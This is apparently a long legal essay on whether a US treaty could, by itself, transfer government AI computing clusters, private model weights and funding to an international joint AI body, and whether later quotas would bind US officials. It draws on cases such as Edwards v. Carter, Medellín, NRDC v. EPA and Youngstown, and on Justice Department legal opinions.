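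The majority's reading of the text is somewhat stronger, because treating every power of Congress as exclusive would leave treaties with little to do. Still, "shall have Power" does not always describe a shared power, as the example of war shows, and the decision has less authority than it sounds. The Supreme Court declined to review it on 15 May 1978, according to the legal database Leagle, but declining to hear a case is not an endorsement of the ruling, and other appeals courts are free to disagree. The Supreme Court once wrote that the power over federal property belongs to Congress "and to it alone", though not in a case about a transfer by treaty.

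Congress eventually legislated anyway. The administration's bill, reprinted in the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Panama Canal Treaty Implementation* (1979), proposed a commission to run the canal, provided for payments to Panama, and covered courts, staff and pensions. The bill's table of contents has no heading for conveying the railway or the canal, which is consistent with the administration's view that the treaty was enough.

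Congress asserted much more control in the Panama Canal Act of 1979. The act's property section, now *22 USC 3784*, said that the Secretary of State "may convey" the railway on 1 October 1979 and other property later. Before each later transfer, the President had to identify the property to Congress, explain the timing and certify how far Panama was complying with the treaty. The section also prohibited any transfer of the canal before 31 December 1999. If the D.C. Circuit was right, the Secretary already had much of the permission that the section gave him. But because officials could rely on the act, nobody had to find out whether the treaty alone would have been enough.

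### From a canal to a computer

The Property Clause covers "Territory or other Property", so its text gives no reason to treat a supercomputer differently from a canal. The Panama transfer also included movable goods, because Article XIII covered equipment used to operate the canal. A 1971 treaty gave Honduras buildings and equipment on the Swan Islands. MacKinnon objected mainly that this property was too minor to count as a precedent. *Jones v. Meehan* suggests that the recipient need not be a foreign state, since the recipient in that case, Moose Dung, was an individual. A treaty could therefore probably convey title to an international organisation.

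The historical argument is weaker for computers, because the delegates of 1787 were debating fisheries and frontiers, and the amendments they rejected concerned territory. Supporters of a transfer could reply that a power to give up land must include a power to give up machines, which are easier to replace. But MacKinnon's comparison with money is stronger here than it was for the canal. A new cluster is worth close to what the government has just paid for it, so giving it away soon after delivery would look very much like sending the purchase price to the joint body. A court that disliked the result could use this similarity to distinguish *Edwards*.

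Existing statutes on federal property would not necessarily prevent the transfer. When a statute and a self-executing treaty conflict, US courts apply the later one under the last-in-time rule. But according to the Library of Congress study, courts do not lightly conclude that a treaty has displaced a statute, so drafters would need to make the conflict explicit.

Two drafting devices in the canal treaty would suit limb A. First, the treaty conveyed only such rights as the United States "may have". The same phrase would give the joint body the government's interest in a machine like Lux and leave AMD and the paying users with whatever rights they held. Second, the treaty provided for transfers on future dates, including the transfer of whatever canal equipment remained in Panama when the treaty ended. A similar clause could cover clusters that the government buys after ratification. However,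 the 1979 act authorised the later transfers to Panama, so no court tested whether the treaty could have carried them out without a statute.

The ruling fits model weights poorly. Limb A covers only clusters, but a government might also own the weights of a model that its scientists had trained. Surrendering every copy would clearly mean giving up property, but if the government sent the joint body one copy and kept another, it is doubtful that it would have "disposed of" anything. In that case, the main legal obstacles would more likely be secrecy rules and export controls than the Property Clause. Where a federal laboratory only runs a company's model under licence, the government does not own the weights, so the treaty would have to reach the company, as in limb B.

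Even if the joint body received good title to the clusters, somebody would have to pay to disconnect, ship and house them.

### Limb C: money and taxes

An appropriation is a statute that lets the government spend a sum for a stated purpose. The Constitution requires one before money leaves the Treasury, and both sides in *Edwards* agreed that a self-executing treaty cannot take its place. A federal court reached the same conclusion in 1852, in *Turner v. American Baptist Missionary Union*. It compared treating a treaty's promise to pay as law to treating a bill as law without the President's signature. The American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement gives the example of a treaty to buy territory for $7.2 million, the price the United States paid for Alaska. Ratification does not appropriate the money, so both houses of Congress must still appropriate it.

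The House of Representatives claimed a role in carrying out treaties as early as 1796. The Jay Treaty with Britain required payments, and the House asked President George Washington for the negotiating papers so that it could judge the treaty for itself. Washington refused because he thought the House had no part in making treaties. After more than a month of debate, the House voted the money. It also resolved that whenever a treaty depended on a law, the House had the right to decide whether carrying out the treaty was wise.

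Chief Justice Oliver Ellsworth believed that the House was as bound to fund a treaty as to pay judges' salaries, while Thomas Jefferson believed it was free to refuse. Jefferson's view prevailed on spending, and the House's discretion was "universally accepted" by 1967, according to the Library of Congress study. For limb C, the joint body's annual income would therefore depend on a vote each year, unless Congress agreed to a longer or permanent appropriation.

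Paying the joint body from the machines' earnings might still require legislation. The canal treaty promised Panama fixed payments of $10 million a year from operating revenues. MacKinnon pointed out that canal tolls went into the Treasury, so the payments might need an appropriation. The majority accepted that Panama's annuities would require legislation. Payments from the government's share of any income from selling time on Lux could require it too. MacKinnon concluded that the treaty was invalid in its existing form, but the majority let the property provisions stand even though the payments needed a statute. On the majority's approach, limb A could take effect before Congress legislated for limb C.

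The government might prefer to fund its contribution with a levy on AI companies, but a treaty that taxed them directly would very probably fail. The Constitution provides that "all Bills for raising Revenue shall originate in the House", and the D.C. Circuit thought that this "appears" to prevent a treaty from imposing taxes. The court was reasonably cautious, because the clause literally concerns only the house in which a tax bill starts. But the House has defended its control over revenue since the republic's early years, and the Senate has usually given way in practice without conceding the principle. In 1844, for instance, the Senate took the view that Congress should set import duties by statute and not by treaty.

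### Limb B: the property of private companies

Treaties can change private rights, sometimes harshly. The debtors in *Ware v. Hylton* (1796) had owed a British firm nearly £3,000 since 1774. During the Revolutionary War, Virginia passed a law that let its citizens discharge such debts by paying the state. In 1780, the debtors paid the state about a third of what they owed and received a discharge for that part. One of their lawyers, the future Chief Justice John Marshall, doubted that the peace treaty of 1783 could annul a state law and destroy rights acquired under it. The Supreme Court held that it could. British creditors could recover their debts even if the debtors had already paid a state treasury, according to the case's headnote in the U.S. Reports.

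Justice Samuel Chase described the treaty power very broadly in *Ware v. Hylton*, writing that "sacrificing public or private property, to obtain peace" could not make a treaty void. He added that state legislatures had uniformly compensated citizens whose property they took for public use. Under *Ware*, a treaty could override a state law that obstructed limb B, such as a rule on trade secrets or on contracts between a developer and its cloud provider.

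*Ware* would help the joint body less than Chase's language suggests. The treaty in that case revived a debt between private parties, so judges could enforce it by giving judgment for the creditor. Limb B, by contrast, would require someone to enter data centres, copy or remove the weights, and take possession of many thousands of chips. The treaty in *Ware* also ended a war and was older than the Bill of Rights.

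A treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), military courts had convicted two women of murdering their husbands, American servicemen stationed in Britain and Japan. International agreements allowed the United States to use military courts there, but the Supreme Court held that those courts could not lawfully try the women because they were civilians. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, summarises the principle as meaning that neither statutes nor treaties can override specific constitutional guarantees.

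An AI company could therefore invoke the Fourth Amendment against unreasonable searches, and the Fifth Amendment against losing its property without due process or just compensation. These guarantees would not necessarily prevent a transfer, but the government would have to follow a lawful procedure and pay the owners. Only Congress could appropriate the money, which Belfield estimates at trillions of dollars for the leading companies.

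The closest precedent for limb B is the Chamizal Convention of 1963, which moved the US–Mexican border near El Paso and gave Mexico about 820 acres. Some of the land had private owners, so the United States had to acquire it first. The convention made this step conditional on "the necessary legislation". Congress then authorised the Secretary of State to obtain the land by "donation, purchase, or condemnation", the last of which is compulsory purchase. The D.C. Circuit explained that a statute was needed because the owners had to be paid. The case leaves open whether a treaty could authorise the seizure itself, but it shows that the government would still need a statute from Congress when it must compensate private owners.

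Limb B's terms suggest that the treaty could not authorise seizure. It obliges "each Party" to transfer the assets, but it gives no official the power to enter a company's premises. It also provides no way to value the property or challenge an order. Drafters could try to avoid the need for seizure by stating that title to private clusters "hereby vests" in the joint body. The owners would then demand compensation, and a court would have to decide whether the President and two thirds of the Senate could expose the Treasury to a very large claim that the House had never considered. Nothing in *Ware* or *Edwards* establishes that they could.

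The government would also need penalties, because a company could otherwise hide a copy of its weights or delete them before the transfer. Lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a crime by itself. Louis Henkin, a law professor whose treatise both sides quoted in *Edwards*, listed criminal laws and appropriations among the obligations that a treaty cannot execute alone.

The reason is less obvious for crimes than for money. Article I, section 8 grants the power to define offences against the law of nations with the same words, "The Congress shall have Power", that the D.C. Circuit considered compatible with action by treaty. On wording alone, a treaty should be able to create such an offence. The rule that it cannot must therefore rest mainly on practice, and on the principle that the government should punish people only under a law that both houses have passed. In its third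 Restatement, from the 1980s, the American Law Institute gave international crimes as an example of a subject that needs a statute, but acknowledged in its notes that there was no definitive authority for reserving any subject to legislation. Even so, a prosecutor would be very unlikely to charge a laboratory's executives under the treaty alone.

The table assumes that the treaty uses direct wording and that the Senate attaches no contrary declaration. Limb D, on further quotas, depends on the legal effect of the Council's later decisions.

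| Limb | What a treaty could do alone | What it could not do alone | How sure the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: government clusters | Pass the government's own title to the joint body, at once or on a later date | Pay to move, house or run the machines | Fairly sure. The D.C. Circuit's ruling supports it, but the case concerned a canal, one judge dissented and the Supreme Court has not decided the point |
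| B: private weights and clusters | Override conflicting state laws and alter some rights between private parties | Override the Bill of Rights, fund compensation, create crimes and, very probably, authorise seizures | Sure on the Bill of Rights and on funding. Lawyers widely accept the rule on crimes, though its basis is unclear. The law on seizure is less certain |
| C: an annual sum | Bind the United States internationally to pay | Release money from the Treasury or impose a tax to raise it | Sure on spending and nearly as sure on taxes |

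## Would later decisions of the international body bind US officials?

Limb D of the model clause lets the Council demand more compute after the treaty is in force. A joint AI project would probably need such a provision, with quotas set each year, because its needs would change. In consenting to the treaty, the Senate would have approved only the method of setting those quotas.

Even if a treaty is self-executing, later decisions under it may not be. In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court refused to treat a judgment of the International Court of Justice as domestic law, although the United States had promised to comply with it. But a quota differs from a judgment because it sets a new rule for the future instead of settling an existing dispute. The closest precedent for limb D concerned a pesticide.

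### The methyl bromide quotas

Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil to kill pests, but the gas also damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on substances that cause such damage, required developed countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005. Farmers had few good substitutes, so the Protocol allowed exemptions for whatever amounts the parties "decide to permit" for "critical uses". Congress had written the Protocol into the Clean Air Act, which let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

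An international meeting therefore set an American quota each year, much as the Council would under limb D. For 2005, the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, then agreed on 8,942 tonnes at an extra meeting in March 2004. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new supplies, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also attached conditions that each country "should ensure" that users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their needs, and that its procedures took available stocks into account.

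The EPA authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. It did not subtract the rest of the national stockpile, which seems to have been at least as large as the whole American quota, and it let farmers without a critical use draw on that stockpile. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. It argued that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to follow the Protocol, and that the Protocol left the details of the exemption to the parties, so the parties' decisions limited the agency's powers under American law.

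NRDC lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The court accepted that the group could sue, but held that the treaty parties' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them.

He doubted that the decisions could constitutionally be law, because Congress would then have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or let other governments help amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He did not resolve that question, because he thought it "far more plausible" to read the Act and the Protocol as creating a continuing political commitment. Nothing in the Protocol suggested that the parties' later decisions would bind domestic courts. The exemption clause was an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce even between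 businesses. The decisions also did not clarify an ambiguous phrase in the treaty, because the treaty contained no details about the exemption.

Randolph compared the case to an imaginary treaty with France and Germany to save fossil fuel. He wrote that if the three governments later agreed on a 45-mile-per-hour limit for all major highways, nobody would think American law had changed. He also noted that the parties had met again after the EPA's rule took effect and had not objected to it. Their silence is rather weak evidence of what 189 countries believed about their decisions, since governments often stay silent for diplomatic reasons.

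Congress had already told the EPA to follow the Montreal Protocol, which was NRDC's best argument. But Congress had defined "Montreal Protocol" to include amendments in force and "adjustments", which are formal changes that need no new ratification. Both sides agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments. A statute that only told the Energy Department to act "consistently with the treaty" might therefore not cover the Council's quotas.

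The case involved the conditions attached to a quota, not its size. If the EPA had authorised 9,000 tonnes of new supplies, NRDC could have relied on the Protocol's own ban, which covered everything the parties had not permitted. The joint body would have no similar argument under limb D, because without a Council decision there is no obligation to transfer anything further.

Senior Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that it was narrow. He contrasted the case with *Day v. Trans World Airlines* (1975), in which another court used a later agreement among airlines to interpret an unclear phrase in an older air travel treaty. A US court might similarly consult a Council decision on whether "computing clusters" includes the networking equipment between the chips. But a decision that raises a quota does not interpret anything, so this approach would not help the joint body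 enforce it.

### When the decision is binding internationally

A political commitment is a promise that governments do not intend to be legally binding. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2018) gives the example of the 1975 Helsinki Accords, in which 35 countries made commitments on borders, human rights and economic cooperation. The joint body could argue that limb D is not a political commitment, because each party "shall transfer" whatever the Council decides. If so, a new quota would be a legal obligation between states.

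The D.C. Circuit had already faced a similar argument in *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976). In a 1971 resolution that the United States voted for, the UN Security Council had called on all states to avoid dealings with South Africa that might "entrench" its unlawful occupation of Namibia. Commerce Department officials nevertheless went to South Africa to discuss the harvesting of seals in Namibia, because an American company wanted permission to import the furs. The State Department warned in writing that approving the imports would breach the country's international obligations. The plaintiffs, who included Americans barred from entering Namibia, asked the courts to stop the contacts and the imports.

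The court assumed for the sake of argument that the resolution was binding, but still ruled against the plaintiffs. The resolution called on governments to act and gave individuals no rights. It also concerned foreign relations, which courts usually leave to the executive branch, and judges had no experience in deciding what might "entrench" an occupation. The court held that the plaintiffs could not enforce the resolution without legislation.

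A compute quota would be much more precise than the word "entrench", which would remove one of these objections. The others would remain, because limb D is addressed to governments and a shared AI project is clearly a matter of foreign relations. The court left open whether a Security Council resolution could ever be self-executing, and noted that the executive branch had not argued that this one was. A president who wanted to deliver the extra compute would have a somewhat better case than the plaintiffs in *Diggs* did, but no official could safely rely on a Council decision alone.

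### How Congress can adopt later decisions in advance

Congress can authorize the President in advance to carry out an international body's later decisions. It did so in Section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*. Section 5 applies "whenever" the Security Council calls on the United States to carry out sanctions. The President may then restrict trade, transport and communications with the target country as far as the sanctions require, without another vote in Congress. Anyone who wilfully violates his orders faces a fine of up to $1 million or, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

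The procedure can be quick. The Security Council adopted a resolution on Rwanda on 17 May 1994, and President Bill Clinton banned arms sales to the country nine days later, partly under this act. His order overrode existing contracts and licences. Such a broad power is easier for Congress to accept because the United States can veto any Security Council sanctions it dislikes, but the model clause gives no country a veto over quotas.

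Congress can also change its mind about complying with an international body's decision. In an earlier case, *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), plaintiffs tried to enforce the American embargo on Rhodesia, which the Security Council had called for. They failed because Congress had since passed an act that overrode whatever obligation existed. In 1977, Congress let the President enforce the embargo regardless of other laws.

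Section 5 is an incomplete model for limb D because it lets the President restrict dealings with a foreign country, but not hand over American property. Section 6 is closer because it lets the President negotiate an agreement on the armed forces and facilities that the United States will make available to the Security Council. Once Congress approves the agreement, he can supply them when the Security Council asks, but the section does not authorize him to supply more than the agreed amount. No president has concluded such an agreement, so this arrangement is untested.

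A fisheries law has a better mechanism for quotas that change regularly. An international commission recommends catch limits for Atlantic tuna and related species, and the Secretary of State decides whether to accept them. Under the *Administration* section of the Atlantic Tunas Convention Act, the Secretary of Commerce "shall" then issue the regulations needed to carry out an accepted recommendation, usually after public comment and a hearing. The regulations may not raise or lower the agreed American quota. The Secretary of Commerce must also suspend the regulations if another country's fishing seriously threatens the commission's aims. Congress might want a similar safeguard in case other members stopped delivering their chips.

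For private property, the nearest model is a U.S. law on sharing oil in an emergency. It lets the President issue a rule requiring American oil companies to send petroleum abroad, at prices the rule sets, when an international energy agreement requires it. He must first send the rule to Congress with a finding that the country's obligations require it, and the rule expires within 12 months. No official may use any other legal authority to allocate oil to other countries for this purpose. A similar law could cover rented data centres, though diverting a company's oil for a price is less intrusive than taking its AI systems.

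Congress can require an agency to follow later changes to a treaty on some matters but not on others. Under a general provision of the Clean Air Act, the EPA must speed up its phase-out of ozone-depleting substances if the parties modify the Montreal Protocol to require it. For methyl bromide, however, Congress barred the agency from setting a schedule stricter than the Protocol's as it stood on 21 October 1998.

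To give limb D effect in advance, a statute would have to refer expressly to the Council's quota decisions, name the official who carries them out, state whether that official "may" or "shall" do so, and specify whose computers the power covers. Congress would be wise to add a ceiling and to require a US official to accept each quota before it takes effect. This acceptance would ease the constitutional doubt in the NRDC case, because an American official would make the binding decision under powers that Congress had defined.

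### A 20 percent increase in year three

Suppose the treaty itself set an initial US quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the capacity of Lux. In year three, the Council raises the quota by 20 percent to 12,000. The Energy Department has enough chips, and the Secretary of Energy wants to know what the law allows.

Without a statute, the Council's decision would not add to the Secretary's powers. If the treaty clearly transferred ownership of the first 10,000 chips, *Edwards v. Carter* would support that transfer, but the Senate never consented to transferring the other 2,000. The Secretary could still use any powers the department already had. If existing law allowed the department to share time on its machines, for instance, it could offer the joint body more hours. In the NRDC case, the D.C. Circuit stressed that the executive branch remained free to cooperate with other countries within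 existing law. But the Council's vote alone would not let the Secretary give away the extra chips or make a cloud company supply them. The negotiators could have avoided this problem by writing both figures into the treaty, with a date for each, but only if they had foreseen the increase.

**If a statute fixed the quota at 10,000**, the Secretary could transfer that amount but would need new legislation to transfer the other 2,000. Relying on a general power over federal property for the rest would be risky, because Congress had considered the amount and chosen a lower one. If the statute also ruled out other sources of authority, as the oil law does, the extra transfer would be plainly unlawful.

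Congress can take years to act, as it has with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). IMF members contribute money according to quotas, and under the U.S. Code's *Congressional authorization needed for certain actions*, no US official may consent to a change in the American quota unless Congress authorises it by law. In December 2023, the IMF's governors approved a 50 percent increase in quotas, according to the IMF (2023). IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* reported that the US Treasury was still seeking congressional approval in October 2026. By then, the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) had moved the deadline for members' consent to 15 November. The IMF can wait for consent, but limb D does not allow for delay. If the Council's deadline passed before Congress acted, US officials would have no legal power to deliver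 the 2,000 H100-equivalents owed, and the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

**If a statute adopted later quotas**, its terms would determine whether they bound US officials. If it followed the tuna law, the Secretary of State would first decide whether to accept the increase. The Secretary of Energy would then have to issue a rule for exactly 12,000 chips and carry out the transfer. If it used "may", like the sanctions law, the transfer would be lawful but optional. A ceiling of 15,000 would allow this increase and another of 20 percent, which would bring the quota to 14,400. A third 20 percent increase would bring it to 17,280, and the Secretary of Energy would have to ask Congress for permission to transfer the last 2,280. If the department ran short of chips, it would also need an appropriation to buy more, even for a quota well below the ceiling.

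## Must the President and officials obey a treaty that is not self-executing?

Suppose existing law lets the Energy Department give outside users time on Lux, and the United States has promised some of that time to the joint body in a non-self-executing treaty. No judge will order the department to keep the promise. The Secretary of Energy may still have to keep it, because officials must follow some rules that courts will not enforce. For instance, the Constitution requires the President to inform Congress "from time to time" about the state of the Union. A court would almost certainly refuse to order such a report, but few lawyers would call the duty optional.

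The same section of the Constitution contains the Take Care Clause, under which the President "shall take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". If a non-self-executing treaty is one of "the Laws", the President and the officials who work for him must carry it out. If it is only a promise to other countries, he may decide on policy grounds whether to keep it. The Supreme Court has never directly settled the question, so officials mostly rely on the Justice Department's answer.

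### The Justice Department's answer

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advises the President and federal agencies on difficult legal questions. According to Maurer's *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'* (2026), the office treats its conclusions as final within the executive branch unless it, the Attorney General or the President reverses them. In 1980, OLC told the FBI that it had no authority to seize a fugitive abroad without the other country's consent. The FBI asked OLC to reconsider, and in June 1989 William Barr, then head of the office, reversed the advice. Most of his opinion, *Authority of the Federal Bureau of Investigation To Override International Law* (1989), concerns the FBI's statutory powers and customary international law (the unwritten rules that states follow in practice and regard as law), and only four paragraphs deal with treaties.

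Those paragraphs are about Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, under which members "shall refrain" from using force against another state's territorial integrity. Barr doubted that the article covered arrests but argued that the President could order an abduction even if it did. He started from *Foster v. Neilson*, where Chief Justice Marshall wrote that a treaty needing legislation "addresses itself to the political, not the judicial department". Barr concluded that such treaties "are not legally binding on the political branches", so keeping one is a political choice and the President may act against it. Elsewhere in the opinion he cited a 1965 concurrence in which an appeals judge, Henry Friendly, left room for a similar presidential power.

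Barr qualified his opinion in ways that matter for a transfer of AI assets. The President must be acting within his constitutional or statutory authority, so the opinion removes an obstacle to using powers he already has but gives him no new ones. Barr did not address treaties that are self-executing or that Congress has implemented. He also recommended that the President or the Attorney General personally approve any operation with a significant chance of breaking international law. He reasoned that courts tolerate such breaches because the executive branch makes political decisions about foreign relations, and that this justification is weaker when a more junior official decides.

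The opinion mattered again when American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026 to bring him to the United States for prosecution. OLC had approved the plan on 23 December in a 22-page opinion for the National Security Council's legal adviser, according to WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). The Justice Department published the 22-page opinion with heavy redactions on 13 January, as Pompilio reported in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (2026).

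T. Elliot Gaiser, who wrote the 2025 opinion, did not decide whether the raid would violate the UN Charter. He thought he did not need to, because international law "does not restrict the president as a matter of domestic law" in cases of extraordinary rendition, the forcible removal of a suspect from another country. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* quotes the passage and rejects it. Gaiser supported his claim with three earlier OLC opinions, including Barr's. Maurer objects that Gaiser never explained why advice about FBI arrests applied to an operation with special forces, a fleet of aircraft and a naval armada. The opinion is therefore good evidence that the executive branch still holds Barr's view, but it adds almost no argument for that view.

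The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) lists Gaiser's opinion separately from its formal published opinions, in its *OLC FOIA Electronic Reading Room*, which carries a general warning that some documents there may not reflect OLC's current views. But the government acted on this opinion within two weeks, and an official would be unwise to assume that OLC has abandoned it.

If a treaty doesn't bind officials, government lawyers may not work out what it requires. Thomas Lee, a former Pentagon lawyer, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (2026) that Trump had plausible claims under international law, such as self-defence or an invitation from the Venezuelan opposition. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) did not address them. The same could happen to a promise of computing time, since nobody in the Energy Department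 would have to decide how many hours it covered.

*Medellín* gave Barr's view some support. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that treaties "are not domestic law" unless Congress has implemented them, or unless they convey an intention to be self-executing and the United States ratified them on that basis. He also rejected Medellín's argument that the Take Care Clause allowed President Bush to carry out the *Avena* judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). According to the official summary that FindLaw reproduces, the argument failed because *Avena* "is not domestic law".

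### The argument that treaties bind the President

The Supremacy Clause makes "all Treaties" supreme law, with no exception for those that need legislation. Ryan Goodman, a law professor, argues in Just Security's *Maduro Capture Operation and the President’s Duty to Faithfully Execute U.N. Charter* that Barr confused a treaty that courts cannot enforce with one that does not bind the President. Louis Henkin had made the same point about *Foster*, where Marshall said only that such a treaty was not yet "a rule for the Court" and did not suggest that the President could disregard it. Marty Lederman, a former OLC lawyer, called Barr's inference a non sequitur.

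Their criticism of the logic is sound. An agency has to obey an act of Congress even if no court can apply it, as Ramsey's comparison with statutes suggests, and Barr gives no reason in his four paragraphs why treaties should be different.

Some defenders of *Medellín* agree with Goodman on this. Curtis Bradley thinks that all treaties are supreme law, whether or not judges can enforce them. Ted Cruz, who argued the case for Texas and won, said in 2008 that the treaties at issue were of course "federal law", and that the justices had considered only whether courts could enforce them. Edward Swaine, another law professor, adds that many people in the founding era thought treaties bound the President even where individuals could not rely on them in court. He also thinks Marshall's phrase may support the view that treaties bind the President, because if a treaty addresses the political branches,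 the President may be the one who has to carry it out.

The explanatory notes by the Restatement (Fourth)'s reporters were more cautious in 2018. They saw "no clear reason at present" to treat non-self-executing provisions in general as less than supreme law. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee was blunter in 2008, writing that all treaties are supreme law, self-executing or not, and that the President must take care to execute them faithfully. One committee cannot settle a constitutional question or speak for the whole Senate, but its statement affects how one should read a Senate declaration that a treaty is non-self-executing. Senators who share the committee's view would intend the declaration to keep judges from enforcing the treaty while leaving the President bound by it.

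Goodman also found that Justice Department lawyers had taken a different position in court. After the United States captured Manuel Noriega, Panama's leader, he claimed prisoner-of-war rights under the Third Geneva Convention. The government accepted that the convention was "the law of the land" and questioned only whether courts could enforce it. This concession is in tension with Barr's view, though the government risked little by making it, because it could still have won on enforcement.

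The executive branch also cannot easily claim that Congress accepted the 1989 opinion, because members could not object to reasoning they had not seen. The Justice Department refused to hand over the opinion, even under subpoena, and Barr's 13-page public summary left out the section on treaties.

### How far the disagreement goes

*Medellín* supports Barr's position better than *Foster* does. The Court relied on Roberts's point about the Take Care Clause to reject one of Medellín's arguments, so the point is harder to dismiss as a passing remark. Roberts also read Article 94 of the UN Charter as letting the political branches decide "whether and how to comply" with an ICJ judgment. If the President and the Senate ratified the Charter on that understanding, a domestic duty to comply would take away a choice they had meant to keep.

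The best reply is that Bush was trying to change the law that Texas courts applied. He would have lacked the power to do that even if he had a duty to comply with *Avena*, so the Court did not need to decide whether he had one. The Court left him free to comply by other means, and Bradley reads the decision narrowly in this way. The "political branches" also include Congress, so the choice may not belong to the President alone. A president who no longer wants to comply can also often withdraw from the treaty openly. A week after Bush issued his memorandum to the state courts, the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing from the protocol under which the ICJ had heard the case.

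Both sides cite Henkin. Barr's opinion quotes a 1972 passage in which Henkin wrote that the Constitution does not forbid the President to violate international law, and that courts will uphold acts within his constitutional powers. This is compatible with Henkin's reading of *Foster* if a treaty is law for the President but he has independent power on some subjects to break it on the nation's behalf. Capturing a fugitive abroad may be one of those subjects. Using a computer in Tennessee is much less likely to be one, because Congress paid for the machine and has express power over federal property.

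The answer probably also depends on which of Vázquez's reasons makes a treaty provision non-self-executing. If the wording is too vague for judges to apply, officials can still try to follow it, and the text of the Supremacy Clause suggests that they must. If the provision calls for legislation, the President can propose a bill, but the Secretary of Energy has nothing to carry out yet.

Goodman argues that Article 2(4) of the Charter is neither vague nor a promise of future legislation, because it prohibits specific conduct and uses the word "shall", which Roberts noted was absent from Article 94. Barr cited two cases for his claim that Article 2(4) was not self-executing, but neither was about that article. In one of them, *Sei Fujii v. State* (1952), California's highest court held that the Charter's human rights provisions were too indefinite to apply, but said that other provisions were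 clear enough to take effect without legislation.

Even if Goodman is right about Article 2(4), the argument applies only partly to AI assets. A government obeys a ban on force by not using force, which requires no money or legal authority. Limb A of the model clause requires a government to act, so its officials need the power to do so.

### Where a president's power comes from

The leading case on presidential power also concerned valuable private assets. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorised the order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that it was unlawful, because a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Courts now usually apply the scheme from Justice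 Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress.

| Position of Congress | The President's power | Example for AI assets |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication | At its greatest: his own powers and everything that Congress can delegate | He orders the transfer of clusters that a statute lists |
| Congress has neither authorised the act nor ruled it out | Uncertain: he has his own powers and perhaps some that he shares with Congress, whose long acquiescence may help him | He offers the joint body government researchers' advice, on a matter that no statute covers |
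| Congress has opposed the act, expressly or by implication | At its lowest: only his own constitutional powers, less any that Congress has over the subject | He orders the transfer of more chips than a statute allows |

Roberts applied this scheme to Bush's memorandum of 28 February 2005, which said that the United States would meet its obligations under *Avena* "by having State courts give effect to the decision". Bush's lawyers argued that the treaties created an obligation and so implicitly authorised him to carry it out, which would have put his power at its greatest.

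Roberts disagreed. He wrote that a president has many political and diplomatic means of keeping a treaty, but cannot make a non-self-executing treaty self-executing on his own. Turning an international promise into domestic law is a task for Congress. When the President and the Senate ratify a treaty on the understanding that it needs a statute, they implicitly deny the President the power to give it domestic legal force without one, so Bush was acting where presidential power is lowest.

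The government also argued that Congress had acquiesced. Roberts replied that acquiescence matters only when Congress has left a question open, and that Congress had not acquiesced anyway. Earlier presidents had responded to ICJ rulings without Congress objecting, but none of them had claimed to displace state law. Congress had also authorised the President to represent the country at the UN and before the ICJ, but Roberts held that this gave the President an international role, not the power to make domestic law. He also rejected a separate argument based on presidents' practice of settling international claims by agreement. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

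For limb B, the decision means that a presidential memorandum could not replace a statute. Suppose a developer keeps its weights in a Texas data centre, and a state judge is protecting them under Texas property law. If the treaty were non-self-executing, Congress could change the law that applies in that courtroom by passing a statute, but the President could not change it by writing to the judge.

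The decision is less directly relevant to the government's own machines, since handing over Lux need not displace state law. But under *Youngstown*, a statute or constitutional provision must still authorize the transfer.

### The official in charge of Lux

Officials can have a duty to do something that they have no power to do. For example, a department may still owe rent under a valid lease when it has no money that its finance officer can lawfully spend on rent.

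If limb A is non-self-executing, the Energy Department official responsible for Lux should still carry out the transfer when a statute permits it and the President orders it. The authority comes from the statute, so nobody has to decide whether the treaty is one of "the Laws".

If no statute permits the transfer, neither the President's order nor proof that he had a duty to keep the treaty would make it lawful. The D.C. Circuit read the Panama Canal treaty as passing title to federal property by itself, but a non-self-executing limb A would not do that. The official could still look for smaller steps that existing law allows, such as sharing research results, while the President asked Congress for a statute.

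An OLC opinion approving the transfer would help the official more than the joint body. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* describes how the office's advice can protect officials who rely on it from later prosecution. JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* reports that Gaiser concluded in the Maduro opinion that the "public authority" doctrine probably protected the people who carried out the raid, though he cautioned that its limits were unsettled. Neither the opinion nor the doctrine would give the joint body good title to a computer that nobody had authority to give away, and a later administration could try to take it back.

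Suppose a statute permits the transfer but the President forbids it. In Barr's view, the President is making a lawful political choice, but in Henkin's, he may be violating the Take Care Clause. The official would almost certainly follow the President, because an executive order of February 2025 makes the President's and the Attorney General's legal opinions binding on federal employees. That does not settle whether anyone outside the executive branch could challenge the refusal in court.

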